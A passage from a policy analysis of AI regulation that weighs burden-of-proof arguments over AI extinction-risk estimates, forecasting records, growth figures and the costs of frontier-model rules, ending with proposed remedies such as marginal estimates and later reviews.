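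This record does not justify cutting every estimate of an AI rule's cost by a standard percentage. The EU's estimate for the AI Act could easily be too low, because officials left out the costs of human oversight and quality management. But much of the cost they counted was staff time spent on documents, which language models can now help to write.

### Who should have to prove what

Some of the difference in treatment comes from an explicit decision about the burden of proof. In 2022 the British government asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Any risk from a model that does not exist yet is hypothetical, and so is a projected £400 billion of growth by 2030. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models than the one he signed a year later,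 on the grounds that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

The best defence of a heavier burden of proof for risk claims is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers. The second is to use a physical model, as astronomers partly do when estimating the danger from asteroids. The third, for a forecaster who has neither, is to offer a personal judgement and point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of these can justify estimates of human extinction from AI, because there are no similar past cases, no reliable model, and no way to measure anyone's skill at predicting such an event.

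Their most original argument is about skill. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. The same rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number that is too high.

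They also cite a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting events such as elections and wars. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 per cent or more.

From this, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, so those who want restrictions must defend their probability estimates. They still want governments to act, and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

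Their three tests are also useful for judging the benefit figures. The OECD's estimate does fairly well because it uses experiments, the history of earlier technologies and an economic theorem. It therefore deserves more trust than a probability of extinction, and treating the two differently is not unequal rigour. Public First's £400 billion figure does much worse because outsiders cannot reproduce it. Nobody has applied the tests to the claim that a particular frontier rule would hold back growth, because officials have not estimated that effect.

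Narayanan and Kapoor are not quite consistent either. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but leave the argument for a later essay. A reader commented under the original essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities because they let the public see who predicts AI progress well and hold forecasters to account. This is a good reason to publish forecasts about AI's abilities, but it does little to justify forecasts of extinction, for the reasons above.

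How much the disagreement matters depends on what a rule would cost. By the previous section's calculations, a rule that delayed AI adoption by three months would have to cut each Briton's risk of death in 2030 by 0.0037 percentage points to break even, and a £50 million rule that caused no delay would have to cut it by about 1 in 3.5 million. The next table compares these thresholds with the tournament estimates of extinction risk alone, each spread evenly over the years to 2100.

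| Risk of extinction by 2100 | Share of one year's risk the delaying rule must remove | Share the £50 million rule must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 10% | 0.07% |
| 0.38% | 75% | 0.6% |

The cheap rule is reasonable under all three estimates if it does any good at all. The expensive one looks worthwhile at 12 per cent but very doubtful at 0.38 per cent. So a government can require a developer to document its tests without first settling the probability, but it probably needs to settle it before imposing a rule that slows the whole economy.

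Casper and colleagues object to the heavier burden for a different reason. They argue that governments that demand strong evidence before acting may never get it, because companies hold the evidence and need not share it. Officials would also miss harms that have not happened before. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights without disaster, which reassured engineers before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes prove very little, since even a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failure on each flight would get through nine flights about 39 per cent of the time.

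They also compare calls for more evidence on AI to the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s, and note that one well-known appeal for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. Those five should have disclosed their ties. But the tobacco comparison is weaker than it sounds, because doctors already had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, and the evidence on AI catastrophe is far less strong.

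The two sides' papers agree more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that produce information, and they list 15 goals for such rules, many of which would probably pass the test of helping even if the risk were negligible. The two sides disagree mainly about bans, licences and long delays. For those, it seems right to ask for better evidence, provided governments have first required companies to supply it.

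### The case that governments overrate the risks

A frightening risk can outweigh the benefits in a policy decision even if neither has been quantified. The US government withdrew Anthropic's two best models for up to 19 days without publishing an estimate of the harm or the loss. When governments do calculate, a very large potential loss can dominate the result. If extinction counts as billions of deaths, even a 1 per cent chance of it outweighs almost any economic gain. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such calculations could lead governments to stop AI development based on a guess.

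Unquantified benefits can also make rules too strict. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that 11 of 30 major US rules reviewed in fiscal 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits. It cites Masur and Posner, who warn that agencies may be using unquantified benefits to justify rules that would fail a proper test. If an official writes that a rule is worth its cost because it protects fundamental rights, nobody can refute that claim with figures.

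The growth figures also omit benefits outside GDP and most future progress in AI, so a minister who relied on them could underestimate the benefits that a lasting restriction would prevent.

The forecasting record supports this last point. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

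| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

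The last row matters most for government figures because official estimates concern output. AI has become capable much faster than most people expected, but forecasters expected it to have little effect on output so far, and they were right. Todd was not always too cautious either, as his forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. His review is a strong reason to update the OECD's assumptions about what AI can do, but a weaker reason to raise its growth rates in the same proportion, since bottlenecks and slow adoption remain.

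Faster progress also brings dangerous abilities forward, so it raises the risks as well as the benefits. It also makes the tournament's low estimates less reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to trust anyone. But they accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence of skill, and on Todd's count the superforecasters did worse on those milestones than the AI experts. This removes one reason for preferring the 0.38 per cent estimate, though it does not show that the estimate is too low.

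The direction of the bias seems to depend on how a government makes the decision. When officials write or repeal ordinary rules, they count the expense to companies most carefully, which favours weaker rules. When security officials act quickly, nobody counts anything, and losses to users are the easiest to overlook. This pattern comes from a handful of cases and may not hold elsewhere.

### Whether any figure changed a decision

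The dates rule out a growth estimate as the reason Britain adopted light regulation. Ritchie and colleagues trace the approach to the government's plans of 2021 and 2022, which built on an "agile" policy from several years earlier. The £47 billion and £400 billion figures first appeared in government documents in 2025. In the EU, the Commission likewise outlined its plans in a white paper in February 2020, more than a year before it published the costs of the AI Act.

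Sometimes officials seem to have chosen the figure to suit the decision. According to Sinden, when the EPA under President Trump set out to repeal a rule protecting wetlands, it produced a new analysis that moved previously quantified benefits into the unquantifiable category. This cut the rule's measured benefits by 85 to 90 per cent, so they no longer exceeded its costs. The Digital Omnibus is a milder case, because the Commission already had a target for cutting administrative costs when it counted the savings.

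In many cases American law does not allow an agency to base its decision on these estimates. Hubbell and Krupnick explain that they serve instead as part of the agency's public justification. Regulators who want a strict rule seem to favour the top of a range, as ministers who want growth do. The EPA opened its press release on the 2024 particle standard by promising "up to $46 billion" in net health benefits, about twice the figure Robinson gives.

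California is the most likely case of a figure changing policy, because its privacy agency narrowed its rules after publishing an estimate of their cost, though the companies might have won those changes anyway. The case also fits the argument for bias, since the figure that seems to have mattered was a cost. Australia is a less likely case, because the government gave a different reason for following the Productivity Commission's advice.

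Another test is whether policy changes when a figure does. The IMF's 2026 estimate for Britain was about half the one ministers had quoted, and there is no sign that this led them to reconsider any AI policy. This suggests that the growth figures mostly supported choices ministers had already made. The figures may still have contributed to inaction. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the government elected in 2024 had not yet delivered the rules it had promised for the most powerful models. A large growth figure makes such a delay easier to defend, but public documents do not show whether it caused the delay.

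### Whether frontier rules threaten the gains from adoption

Supporters of frontier rules can use the growth figures to support their case. The OECD's gains all come from firms adopting AI with roughly the abilities it had in 2023, so ministers could have both the £140 billion and strict testing. A testing rule would not worsen the obstacles British firms often mention, which are a lack of skills and of identified uses for AI.

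The reply is that firms adopt AI because it keeps improving. A company that found the 2023 models too unreliable for its accounts may well use a 2026 model, so "no identified use" could partly mean that no model was good enough yet. AI companies earn far more revenue from recent models than they did from older ones. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because some customers would have come anyway as they learned about the technology.

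Both arguments are partly right, and which one applies depends on how long the restriction lasts. In the earlier illustration, a new generation of models that could speed up another 10 per cent of tasks raised total factor productivity by 1.2 per cent over a decade. Applying the OECD's multiplier of 1.5 gives a 1.8 per cent rise in labour productivity.

| Restriction on the new models | Loss to the British economy |
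|---|---|
| Three-month delay | About £1.3 billion a year while the gain builds up |
| Permanent block | About £51 billion a year after ten years |

These sums use the £2,840 billion economy that DSIT expects in 2030 and assume the gain builds up evenly. They also assume no competitor offers an equally good model, so they probably overstate the loss from a rule that affects one developer. The claim that frontier rules threaten little of the gains from adoption is therefore reasonable for a short delay but fails for a rule that freezes AI at its present level. A series of short delays could add up to a loss between the two.

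Governments could measure how much firms lose from a delayed release by asking a sample of them each quarter which models they use, for which tasks, and what they started doing after a new release. If most firms kept using older models for a year, they would lose very little from a three-month delay.

### Which remedies would help most

Officials could help most by publishing marginal estimates for every proposed frontier rule: the share of AI's benefits that depends on the affected models, how long the rule would delay them, and how much harm the rule must prevent to break even. The first estimates would be rough, but critics could then argue about the quantity relevant to the decision.

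Ranges are easy to provide, but they are often dropped when an estimate is quoted, as happened with the £140 billion. A simple rule would bar ministers from quoting the top of a range without the bottom. A range can also make an estimate seem more certain than it is if it leaves out important uncertainties, as the OECD's range leaves out uncertainty about the time saved per task.

Adjustments for optimism bias are hard to apply to AI, because forecasters have underestimated its abilities and the IMF has already halved its growth estimate for Britain. Governments would do better to test several values for each doubtful assumption and report which ones change the decision.

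Independent review works only if reviewers examine both sides, which the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board did not do for the AI Act. Reviewers should treat a missing estimate as a fault that needs explaining, and should examine repeals and delays as closely as new rules. They should also review the growth figures in national strategies, which now get the least scrutiny and the most publicity. But review has limits, since the EPA abandoned its methods for valuing health benefits even though expert panels had supported them for decades.

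Later checks are the only remedy that can show whether the estimates were accurate. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning them when a government adopts a rule, because researchers who start years afterwards often find that nobody collected the data. Morgenstern describes several studies that compared regulated factories with similar ones outside the rule. Such comparisons will be difficult for frontier AI because there are only a few developers and a rule may cover all of them. Officials could still record what each test found, how long it took and when the same model became available in other countries. The reporting duties that Casper and colleagues want would supply some of the same information about harms. Even with a good record, officials would not know the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, but within a few years they would know what the rule had cost and whether the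 tests were finding anything.
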